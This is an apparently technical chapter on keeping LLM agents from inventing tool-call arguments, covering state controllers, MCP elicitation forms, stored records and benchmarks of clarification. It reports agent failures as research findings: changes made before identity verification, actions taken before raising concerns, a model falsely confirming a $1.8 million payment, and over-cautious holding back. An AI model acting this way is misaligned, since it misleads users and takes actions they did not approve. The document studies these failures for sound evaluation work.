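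A rule written in code guarantees something only if the model can't bypass it. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) found this with a state machine, a program that moved a banking agent through phases such as verification, planning and execution. The program limited which tools the model could use in each phase and, before execution, checked that the agent had verified the customer's identity.

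The check didn't work reliably, because the program sometimes misidentified the phase of the conversation, and the model could then change an account before verifying anyone. Lim and colleagues next tried a much simpler design, which let the model run the conversation freely but intercepted every call that would change something and blocked it if verification hadn't happened. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro when it had all the bank documents it needed.

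| Design | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on each call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The 0% follows from the design, because the check blocks every such call. The useful finding is that the check didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, though Lim and colleagues tested it on only one model and ran each task once.

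The state machine did badly with other models too. It significantly lowered task success for four of five models when they had the right documents. It also lowered the share of account-changing calls with correct arguments in nine of ten combinations of model and document access, by as much as 35 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Written instructions in the prompt raised that share in all ten, although they cannot guarantee that a model will comply.

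These results seem to conflict with Genie's, possibly because newer models need less guidance. The difference may also arise because Genie accepts information in any order, while the state machine took tools away from the model based on its guess about the phase. Nobody has run both designs on the same tasks, so either explanation could be right.

Joshi and colleagues also had trouble with NeMo Guardrails, a framework for controlling LLM conversations. They wrote two restaurant-booking programs in it, one of which contained a loop for every missing value. Both worked in ten out of ten attempts when the user only asked to book a restaurant. When the user also gave the restaurant, date and time, neither program ever asked for the number of people. The model usually replied that it couldn't make bookings, and this free reply apparently took the place of the loop.

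For the courier, the safest arrangement is to let only the controller call `book_pickup`. A developer who prefers to let the model run the conversation can still run the same check before the tool executes.

### What the controller can't know

With the check in the right place, the controller guarantees that no call runs with an unfilled required field. It can also guarantee that every value has the right type and comes from the allowed list, and that the customer confirmed these exact values. But it can't guarantee that the model didn't invent a value. If the customer writes "Collect my parcels on Friday" and the model records `parcel_count = 2`, the controller accepts it because 2 is a valid number. The model has then invented the value in the record instead of in the call, and the agent never asks how many parcels there are.

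In one of Genie's published examples, a student gives a name, an ID and an email address, and the model's update also records that the student is not an international student. The model may have filled in that last value without being told it. An earlier message could also have supplied it, but the appendix quotes only the one turn.

Stricter validation catches some bad values. In another conversation, Genie booked a restaurant for 87,236 people because that is a whole number and the user had confirmed it; a maximum party size would have stopped the booking. In the conversation with seven confirmations, which Joshi and colleagues present as a good example, Genie booked a table for 1 p.m. at a restaurant it had earlier described as open from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. The developer has to write a rule for each such case, and no such rule can detect an invented "morning", because the courier does collect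 in the morning.

Source tags with quotations help with that, within the limits described earlier. Confirmation is the other defence, but it depends on the user reading carefully. In one sample conversation, a student asked to enrol in CS 448, Genie listed CS 448B in its summary, and the student approved it. The agent had been describing CS 448B, so the student may have meant that course, but the approval is weak evidence of which course they wanted.

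Confirmation also depends on the agent showing the user the real values. GPT-4 Turbo once asked a user to confirm a booking at "Best BBQ in San Francisco" and then booked a restaurant it hadn't named. Genie's model sometimes asked users to confirm "all the fields" without listing them, and one user replied "what details". It would be better for the controller to print the summary from the record without using a model.

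The controller has even less control over the rest of the reply. The user who booked for 87,236 people was only trying to fool Genie. When the user asked whether the cost was about $1.8 million, Genie's model confirmed it, and later confirmed that the payment had arrived. These are fabricated statements, not hallucinated arguments, but they show that the model can write false things to the customer even when the record is correct.

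### Letting the tool's server ask

A form can avoid part of this problem, because the customer's answer can go into the call without the model rewriting it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting LLM applications to tools, has a feature for this called elicitation. In MCP, a client in the LLM application sends calls to a server that provides the tools. If a call is incomplete, the server can use elicitation to request the missing values from the user.

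Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) introduced the feature in June of that year. Before the July 2026 revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the server opened its own request to the client while still handling the original call. Now the server ends its reply with a request for the information it needs, and the client makes the call again with the answers attached. Model Context Protocol (2026) says the change was made because the old method needed a connection that stayed open, while the new one lets any copy of the server handle any request.

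If the first call to the courier contains only the date, the server could return this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "pickup_details": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "The courier needs three more details for Friday.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
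            "address": {
              "type": "string",
              "oneOf": [
                { "const": "addr_01", "title": "14 Mill Lane" },
                { "const": "addr_02", "title": "3 Station Road" }
              ]
            },
            "time_window": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["morning", "afternoon", "evening"]
            },
            "parcel_count": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20 }
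          },
          "required": ["address", "time_window", "parcel_count"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client shows the customer a form with the two street names. When the customer picks one, the client sends the matching ID. Under the Model Context Protocol, these forms can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and fixed lists, but no fields nested inside other fields. The client must let the user review and change the answers before sending them.

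If the client's second call still lacks necessary information, the server should ask again instead of returning an error, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*. The server can also attach its own notes about the call, which the client is supposed to send back unchanged. A dishonest client could alter them, so the server has to verify any notes that affect what it does.

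The user can respond to a form in three ways.

| Reply | What the user did | What the courier's server could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Submitted the form | Check the values and book |
| Decline | Explicitly refused | Stop asking and offer booking by phone |
| Cancel | Closed the form without choosing | Leave the fields unfilled and ask later |

This records more than Genie's policy does, because it separates a refusal from a missing answer. However, the reply applies to the whole form, so a customer who will give the address but not the number of parcels has to decline everything, unless the server makes the number optional or puts it in a separate form.

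Servers must not use these forms for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, but they may ask for a home address. To collect a secret, the server sends a link to a secure web page, a method that Model Context Protocol (2025) added that November. The user enters the secret there, and it never passes through the client or the model. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the link. Servers could formerly notify the client once the user had finished, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes that notification as of the July 2026 revision, so the client must now repeat the call to check.

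Elicitation works only if the model leaves the missing value out of its call to the server. If the tool's input schema requires `time_window`, the model may invent "morning", and the server won't ask the customer for a value it already has. The developer should therefore make the field optional in the input schema and required on the form. Omitting it from the input schema is safer, since only the form can then supply it, but customers who have already said "evening" will have to repeat it. The server could show the model's value on the form as a default, though a customer in a hurry might submit an invented "morning" without noticing.

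An accepted form doesn't prove that a person filled it in either. The protocol allows the client to collect answers from the user "or other sources". According to the documentation for django-stateless-mcp, a library for building MCP servers, users of Claude Code can set it to answer forms automatically. Dedalus Labs, which provides software for MCP clients, gives an example that accepts every form with its default values when no user is present. The server can't distinguish these answers from a person's by the reply alone, so if it tags them as "user", it records the wrong source. It's safer not to put a default on any field that only the customer can answer.

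Some applications don't support elicitation. The same django-stateless-mcp page lists Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as supporting it, but not the Claude website or Google's Gemini CLI. The server must not send a form to a client that hasn't declared support, so it has to report the missing fields as an ordinary error instead. A courier that expects such clients therefore still needs its own controller to turn the error into a question.

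## Storing the record or rereading the conversation

The agent has to keep track of each value for the rest of the conversation, whether it came from a form or a chat message. It can reread the whole conversation on every turn, keep a prose summary, or update a stored record. The choice matters most when a value changes. For example, a customer might ask for a pickup on Friday, answer the other questions, and then write "I'm away on Friday after all. Make it Monday."

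| Method | What the agent has after the change | How the date can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the conversation | Both days, in the customer's own words | The model uses Friday, or the software has cut the message about Monday to save space |
| Keep a summary | A sentence about a Monday pickup | A rewrite drops the date or blurs it to "early next week" |
| Update a record | `date = 2026-12-14` | The model misses the change, and Friday stays in the record |

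Rereading the conversation keeps all the evidence, but the model has to work out which day applies again on each turn. A summary is shorter, but each version usually builds on the last, so a detail that drops out is lost. With a record, the model works out the date once and stores it. Joshi and colleagues gave Genie a formal record because models lose track of details in longer conversations.

Outdated values in the conversation can also worsen results. In *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn search, using the full history worked better overall than using only the last message in all 22 setups. But when users had revised their request, using only the last message worked better in 10 of the 22.

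### What happens to the old value

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as they handled service dialogues such as hotel searches. The models kept no record. To find out what information the models had available, the researchers trained simple classifiers on their internal activity to predict the correct state, as annotated in the datasets.

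Just before a model wrote a database query, the classifiers could tell fairly well which fields the query should contain, but they recovered the exact value only 18% to 31% of the time. This rose to between 62% and 94% when the researchers supplied the name of the field. At the point where the user had stated the value, the classifiers recovered it 96% to 99% of the time. The model seems to retrieve a value mainly when it starts writing the field.

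After a user changed a value, the model could still read both the old and the new one in the conversation. To test whether the old mention caused errors, the researchers took queries that wrongly used the old value and blocked the model's access to that mention. This corrected 17 of 28 errors by Qwen 7B and 47 of 121 by Llama 8B, while blocking unrelated text corrected at most 11%. When the user had mentioned both values, Qwen used only the old one in 4% of cases and Llama in 14%. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

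### Rebuilding the state as JSON

Dokme and Heck then had five of the models search for hotels, restaurants and attractions on behalf of simulated users, with 1,000 goals per model. In one version, the model received a prompt with a list of the allowed fields and an instruction to write the user's current state as a JSON object before each search. Code then turned the object into a query.

The researchers compared this with a small, separately trained state tracker and with a method that edits the model's own query. In the editing method, a classifier uses the model's internal activity to propose fields to add or remove. Code then takes any new value from the user's latest explicit statement and keeps any field that the user's words support, even if the classifier proposed removing it.

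| Method | Queries exactly right | Model's right queries kept | Model's wrong queries corrected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | | | 27.2% |
| JSON prompt | 35.3% | 50.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| JSON prompt with ten examples | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% | 36.3% |
| Trained tracker | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Selective editing | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| Correct state supplied | 98.3% | | | 42.3% |

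The JSON prompt helped a little on average, but it broke about half of the queries the model had already got right. For two of the five models, it made queries less accurate overall (OLMo 32B fell from 48.2% to 33.0%). Selective editing did much better because it left most of each query unchanged.

None of these methods, including the JSON prompt, carries values from one turn to the next. The table therefore compares ways of rereading the conversation and is only weak evidence against storing a record. If anything, it is a reason to update only the fields that the latest message affects.

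Of the 21,591 changes that selective editing made, 12,641 were deletions, and 98.5% of those removed fields that didn't belong in the query. Many of these fields were probably hallucinated arguments, though some may have held values the user had since dropped.

When the models were given the correct state, almost every query was right, but they completed only 42.3% of tasks, ranging from 22.3% for Llama 8B to 69.0% for OLMo 32B. They still had to write the replies and steer the conversation. A courier's controller would avoid part of this problem by making the booking itself.

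### Structured state and prose summaries

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) directly compared structured state with prose summaries in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. GPT-5 began each task, GPT-4.1 condensed that first part into one of the two formats, matched in length, and another model finished the task. In one kind of task, the model taking over had to report a project's current details after the user had changed some of them. In another, it had to finish handling an order without repeating an address update. Each of the 739 tasks had 8 to 17 pass-or-fail checks.

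| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.34% | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 89.73% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.76% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.51% | 57.9% |
| The correct final state | 98.30% | 85.3% |

Structured state scored 5.42 points higher than the summary on average, and the share of tasks that passed every check was 9.3 percentage points higher. Part of the gap came from the set-up, because the length limit cut off 284 summaries and, for coding tasks, GPT-4.1 received the names of the required output fields only when writing the structured version. On the 429 tasks with neither problem, the average advantage was 3.04 points (95% interval 2.07 to 4.03). This is decent evidence that structure helps, although the two versions may also have differed in which facts they included.

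The study measures task completion and doesn't count invented values. It also provides little evidence about outdated values. In tasks where users changed details, the six models tested left old values out of their reports about 97% of the time, with either structured state or a recent transcript. The full history beat structured state for all six models, so a short record isn't a complete substitute for the conversation.

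A correct entry didn't always prevent errors either. In 114 runs where the structured state clearly marked the address update as complete, two models each repeated the update once.

### Updating a record after every message

GPT-4.1 wrote each structured state once, at the handoff. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a record that a model updates after every message. Their system, StateMem, stores each fact with its source message and speaker. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system keeps the old one for auditing but hides it from the model that answers questions.

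Fan and colleagues tested StateMem on their own benchmark of long conversations designed to tempt a model into a particular wrong answer, often an outdated value. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of questions correctly when it read the whole conversation and 36.3% when it used StateMem. Storing facts without marking the replaced ones gave 17.4% accuracy, and adding the marks raised this to 29.8%. On LongMemEval, a more general memory test, StateMem did about as well as the full conversation (65.6% against 66.6%). Fan and colleagues acknowledge that StateMem's design mirrors the traps in their benchmark, so the gain on that benchmark is probably an upper limit.

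They also found that rereading works better when the model, before answering, writes out the history of each relevant value with message numbers, such as "Friday in message 1, Monday in message 9". On samples of 60 questions, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and search systems. A control prompt that asked for notes of the same length without the value histories produced part of the gain, and the histories themselves added 15 to 32 points. For a short pickup conversation, this method may be nearly as good as a stored record, but the controller would still need the final values in a form it can check.

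### Form Fill, a clinical system in use

Hippocratic AI, which makes telephone agents for healthcare, uses a stored record in calls with patients. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe this component, Form Fill, in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. Each form lists questions, and each answer must have the right type, such as a phone number, or stay marked as not filled.

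Spoken conversations add other errors. Patients answer out of order or correct themselves later, and the software that transcribes the call can get their words wrong. In one example, it transcribed the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter "C".

Form Fill both stores answers and rereads the conversation. During the call, it identifies which question the patient is answering and takes a value from only the nearby messages, so that it doesn't attach an answer to the wrong question. After the call, a separate pass rereads the entire transcript and collects its own candidate for each field, with evidence. A final step compares the candidates and either chooses a value or marks the field as unresolved.

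The company had experts recheck every field in a random 2.5% of its calls. In two periods in late 2025, 0.117% and 0.17% of fields needed correction, and 0.58% and 0.44% of calls had at least one wrong field. Of the calls with an error, 60% went wrong because of speech recognition or the surrounding software, and 40% because Form Fill misidentified a question or answer.

These error rates are very low for live calls, but they come from the company's own audit and don't separate invented values from misheard or missing ones. They also describe the record after the second pass. A courier that books during the call would depend on the first pass, for which the company gives no separate figure. The second pass and the other checks seem to matter a lot, because the company reports a form-filling error rate of 15.0% for its main model alone and 0.5% for the full system.

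### When the stored value is wrong

If the model misses the change to Monday, the record still contains Friday, and the controller uses Friday on every later turn. A model that rereads the conversation has another chance to notice the change each time. Rereading doesn't remove old mistakes completely, because the conversation includes the agent's own messages. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, concludes from earlier studies that models may rely too much on previous wrong turns.

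A wrong entry in the record can outweigh what the user said, so showing the model both the record and the conversation doesn't solve the problem. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models in five scenarios where the user changed or withdrew an earlier instruction. Some runs included a stored note of the user's instructions.

| What the model received | Followed the old instruction |
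|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2.9% |
| Conversation and an outdated note | 74.3% |
| Conversation and an updated note | 0% |

Each row covers only 35 cases, and the instructions were standing rules for the model's replies, not tool arguments. But the gap is so large that an outdated date in the pickup record would probably have a similar effect.

Reading a value back to the customer catches some of these errors early. Form Fill does this for names, phone numbers, email addresses, medications and dates, and stores the value only if the patient confirms it. This adds a turn, so the courier might do it only for the address and date. It is especially useful on the phone, where the stored quotation comes from the transcript and may contain the same mistake as the value. The customer knows what they said and can notice a wrong day.

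In a text conversation, keeping the words an entry came from makes a wrong entry easier to find and repair. The customer's words alone may not be enough, though. If the agent offers Monday and the customer replies "Yes, that's fine", the reply doesn't contain a date. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, found this problem when they dropped most of the assistant's messages from conversations. Values that users had stated directly survived, but an acceptance of an earlier offer became impossible to interpret. The record should therefore keep the agent's question with the answer.

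The blind check suggested earlier for source tags, in which a second model produces a value without seeing the record, could also catch a missed change of date. It resembles Form Fill's second pass, but the courier would have to run it before booking.

Even when the record does change to Monday, the evening slot may no longer be valid, a problem that Genie leaves to the developer. Instead of writing separate code for each field, the developer can list which fields depend on which, and have the code that changes a value flag the dependent ones:

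```python
DEPENDENTS = {
    "address": ["time_window"],
    "date": ["time_window"],
}

def change(record, name, value, words):
    field = record.fields[name]
    field.history.append((field.value, field.words))
    field.value, field.words, field.state = value, words, "filled"
    for other in DEPENDENTS.get(name, []):
        if record.fields[other].state == "filled":
            record.fields[other].state = "recheck"
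```

When the controller finds a field marked `recheck`, it looks up Monday's timetable. If the evening is available, it marks the field as filled again. If not, it clears the value and asks the customer for another time. Clearing the field straight away would be simpler, but the controller would then ask for another time even when the evening was still available.

StateMem flags dependent facts in much the same way, with mixed results. Removing the flags raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lowered it from 23.3% to 22.2% with Qwen-3.5-9B. In the longer conversations, flagging lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on questions where the original answer was still right. StateMem uses a model to find the links between facts and decide whether a flagged fact still holds. A courier's form has only a few links, all known in advance, and a timetable lookup can show whether the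 evening slot still exists.

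## Testing for hallucinated arguments and unneeded questions

A record with a controller may remove most of the invented values in one agent and do little for another, so a developer has to measure the effect. Most published scores don't help much, because they measure whether an agent completed its task or matched an expected call, and an agent can do both with an invented value.

### What to count

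Five measures cover most of what a developer needs. Each is easy to score well on alone, so they belong together in a report.

| Measure | Definition | How an agent could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated arguments per call | Values with no supporting source, divided by the number of tool calls | Never call the tool |
| Correct questions | Share of the gaps only the user can fill that the agent asks about | Ask about every field |
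| Unneeded questions | Questions per conversation whose answer the agent had, could have looked up, or didn't need | Never ask |
| Correct final calls | Share of tasks whose last call has every value right and supported | Have the customer confirm everything |
| Completed tasks | Share of tasks in which the user gets what they wanted | Guess whenever the odds are good |

The rate of hallucinated arguments per call can look small just because most requests are complete. If 100 of 1,000 pickup requests lack a time window and the agent invents one in 50 of them, the rate is only 0.05 per call, but the agent has invented a time window for half of the requests that lacked one. Both figures are worth reporting.

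### Why matching a reference call isn't enough

Many benchmarks compare the agent's call with a reference call that contains the values the user had in mind, such as a morning pickup.

| What happens | Value in the call | Matches the reference | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer never mentions a time and the agent guesses | morning | Yes | Yes |
| The customer never mentions a time and the agent guesses | evening | No | Yes |
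| The customer says "morning" and the agent misreads it | evening | No | No |
| The agent asks and records the answer | morning | Yes | No |

Suppose 30 customers don't mention a time, and each window is equally likely to be the one they want. An agent that always guesses will be right about 10 times, so the comparison will count only about 20 of its 30 hallucinated arguments as errors. If the agent also misreads the time for five other customers, the total will be about 25 errors, including five misreadings that need a different remedy.

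A test author can reduce lucky guesses by choosing a hidden value that models rarely pick. For example, if a model nearly always writes "morning", the hidden value should be "evening". A person or program must still look for the source of each value to tell invented values from misread ones.

### Paired tests

An agent that always asks a question will get a perfect score on a test containing only incomplete requests. Paired tests prevent this by giving the agent two versions of each request. One is complete, such as "Collect my three parcels from Mill Lane on Friday morning", and the other leaves out the word "morning". The agent passes the pair only if it books the complete request but not the incomplete one.

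Suppose an agent handles 85 of 100 complete versions and 80 of 100 incomplete versions correctly. It fails 15 of one kind and 20 of the other. If all 15 failures fall in pairs where it also fails the incomplete version, 20 pairs fail and the paired score is 80. If no pair contains two failures, 35 pairs fail and the score is 65. In general, with percentages $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\; a+b-100) \;\le\; \text{paired score} \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

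If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the expected paired score is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The two separate scores therefore can't replace it.

An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always asks. If an agent ignores the content of the request and acts with probability $p$, it passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. The pairs cover eight reasons not to act: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, a high-stakes action, insufficient tools, a tool failure, conflicting evidence, and a risk that emerges during the task. Language models wrote the tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed.

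To pass the version where it shouldn't act, an agent has to withhold the action and also say so, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. Over all eight categories, Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) had the highest paired scores. These are the results for some of the models on missing parameters:

| Model | Both versions right | Incomplete version right, given that the complete one was |
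|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 36.9% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The gap between the two Gemini models is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

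Dividing the paired score by the conditional score gives a rough success rate on complete requests. The rate is about 93% for Gemini 3 Flash, which also mostly went ahead when a value was missing. It is about 68% for GPT-5, so in many of its failed pairs, GPT-5 failed even the request with no missing values.

None of these scores is a rate of hallucinated arguments. About half of the benchmark's tasks ask for a report rather than an action, so an invented value would appear in the reply, not in a tool call. An agent can also fail without inventing anything, by withholding the action but telling the user nothing. Across the benchmark, this happened in 17.8% of the runs where agents shouldn't have acted (37.6% for Kimi K2.5). In another 19.7% of those runs, the agent acted anyway.

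Liu and colleagues call the remaining failures, 2.6% of runs, post-hoc abstention. The agent takes the action and then tells the user that it is holding back or needs clarification. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in 10.1% and 8.6% of the relevant runs that involved changing something. A test that reads only the agent's last message would count a question asked after the action as a good one, so tests also have to check the tool calls.

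### Task skill and restraint

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the versions where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. A model that passed one version of a pair was slightly less likely to pass the other (the correlation averaged −0.10). Liu and colleagues conclude that restraint is largely independent of task-solving ability.

I'd put it a little more weakly, because a negative correlation within pairs could arise even if the two abilities went together. A task that looks risky may make an agent pause on both versions, which helps it on one and hurts it on the other. Liu and colleagues also calculated a measure that allows for this:

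$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is how often the agent holds back when it should, and the false-alarm rate is how often it holds back when it shouldn't. The function $z$ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the agent distinguishes better between the two versions, however cautious it is overall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.06), GPT-5.5 (1.78) and Claude Opus 4.7 (1.73) scored highest, and GPT-4o (0.99), the oldest proprietary model in the test, scored lowest. So restraint seems to improve with newer flagship models, though not reliably. DeepSeek V4 Pro was barely better than V3.2 at making the distinction (1.32 against 1.27) and was more inclined to act.

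The distinction between caution and discrimination matters for prompting. Liu and colleagues added either a mild or a strong instruction to the system prompts of three models. The mild instruction was that the agent may ask or decline if something important is unclear. The strong one was to check the request for gaps and contradictions, and never to guess.

| Model | Paired score, no instruction | Mild | Strong | Wrongly held back, none → strong |
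|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

The same prompt can help one model and make another ask unneeded questions. The instructions helped the two models that had acted too readily, but made Opus hold back on two in five requests that it should have carried out. A developer who tested only incomplete requests would have missed this problem, because Opus handled 92.9% of those correctly with the strong instruction, up from 79.0%.

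The 17 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both still asked for clarification too rarely in PersonaCUABench, so the problem probably persists, but that benchmark's scores aren't comparable with these.

### Asking when the answer is available

AgentAbstain accepts any clarification request on an incomplete task, and no user answers the request. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whole conversations between a simulated driver and a car's voice assistant, which has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules.

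The benchmark's 50 disambiguation tasks are the most relevant here. In each, the agent must resolve an ambiguity, sometimes by asking the driver and sometimes by checking information it can already access, such as a stored preference for the fastest route. If that information exists and the agent asks anyway, it fails the task, and few benchmarks penalise unneeded questions so directly.

Another 90 tasks, called hallucination tasks, remove a tool, one of a tool's parameters, or part of a tool's result, and the agent has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants. A "missing parameter" here is a field that the tool no longer has, not a value that the user left out, so these tasks mostly test for fabricated results and claims rather than made-up arguments.

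Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task three times.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, right all three times | Hallucination tasks, all three | Disambiguation tasks, all three | Disambiguation tasks, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 27% | 22% | 50% |

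On 32% of the disambiguation tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A single run therefore provides little evidence of whether the agent can do such a task reliably.

About 90% of GPT-5's disambiguation failures came from acting too soon, according to Kirmayr and colleagues. Acting too soon includes both guessing and asking the driver before checking the car's data. The figure therefore combines invented values with unneeded questions, and a developer fixing the agent would have to read the conversations to find out which was more common.

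### The Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* is one of the best-known tests of tool calling. Its multi-turn tasks include a category in which the user's request lacks a parameter. Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, a third-party list of results, gives these figures for models from the Qwen family as of April 2026:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Missing function | Missing parameter |
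|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 58.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 43.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% |

All four models do much worse when a parameter is missing. AgenticQwen-30B-A3B appears to be Qwen3-30B-A3B with further training for agent work. If so, that training added 13 points on ordinary tasks and 38 points when a function was missing, but only one point when a parameter was missing. This is the clearest sign in these results that general agent training may not teach a model to ask for missing values.

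The figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models. Kirmayr and colleagues also note that an earlier version of the leaderboard, BFCL v3, uses conversations collected in advance. In such a test, the user's next message is the same whatever the agent asks, so the score can't measure the quality of the agent's questions.

### Errors in the benchmarks

A low score can also come from a faulty test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (July 2026) had three experts read 496 complete runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and compare their own verdicts with the official ones.

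| Benchmark | Runs read | Official verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

BFCL compares the state of a simulated system after the agent's calls with an expected state. Some mismatches were real failures, but others came from punctuation or from fields that didn't matter to the task. The audit doesn't report wrong passes and wrong failures on BFCL separately, and it used only one model there, so nobody can use it to correct the Qwen scores. But a difference of a few points between two models on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one is better.

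In one faulty τ²-Bench task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent still passed because the expected database was the same as the original one. A test of incomplete requests that checks only that no booking was made would likewise pass an agent that never asked for the missing values.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because a model writes new grading criteria for every run.

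The original tau-bench also has faulty tasks. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The entropy-based system that chose between asking and looking, and the clarifier trained on information gain, both used 50 airline tasks from tau-bench. A faulty task affects every method in a comparison, so the differences between methods should be more reliable than the absolute success rates.

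### Errors by judges

Checking every argument by hand takes a long time, and a model could do most of the checking. But the model judges that Ma and colleagues studied tended to look for a matching value in the text they were given, which makes their judgments less reliable when that text is incomplete.

The researchers took 257 requests and moved one value from the user's message into the result of an earlier lookup, which listed the correct entry among seven wrong ones. Judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of the result. When the correct entry was within that part, the four judges scored correct values above wrong ones 92% to 99.9% of the time. When it came later, the rate fell to 40–49%, below chance, because a wrong value was still visible and the judges tended to score it higher. Three of the judges could also take the full history, and with it they were right at least 98% of the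 time.

If a judge checks the pickup agent's calls against a shortened transcript, it may count an address that the agent properly looked up as hallucinated. An agent that looks more things up will then seem to invent more. The judge needs the full history and the schema, with every default labelled.

### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all multi-turn results on clarification questions come from conversations in which a model plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people on 165 tau-bench tasks, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models tested as simulated users, reaching up to 77.8%.

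Simulated users tend to give all their information at once. In an example from the paper, one provides a full name, email address, order number and order date in its first message, where a real customer would say only that they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. This matters when testing clarification questions, because if the simulated user volunteers a missing value, the agent never has to notice that it was missing.

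*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that 56.3% of agents' messages to people contained a question, compared with 51.8% of their messages to simulated users. The difference is small, but it suggests that simulations slightly understate how often agents ask questions in practice.

Making the simulated user more realistic isn't easy. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The simulated user can also make mistakes. In five runs of CAR-bench with GPT-5, these mistakes lowered the share of tasks passed in all five runs by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the type of task.

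Even the human figure may make the agent look better than it would with real customers. The participants were paid to play a customer and had the task details in front of them, while a real customer may have to go and count the parcels.

### The burden of questions

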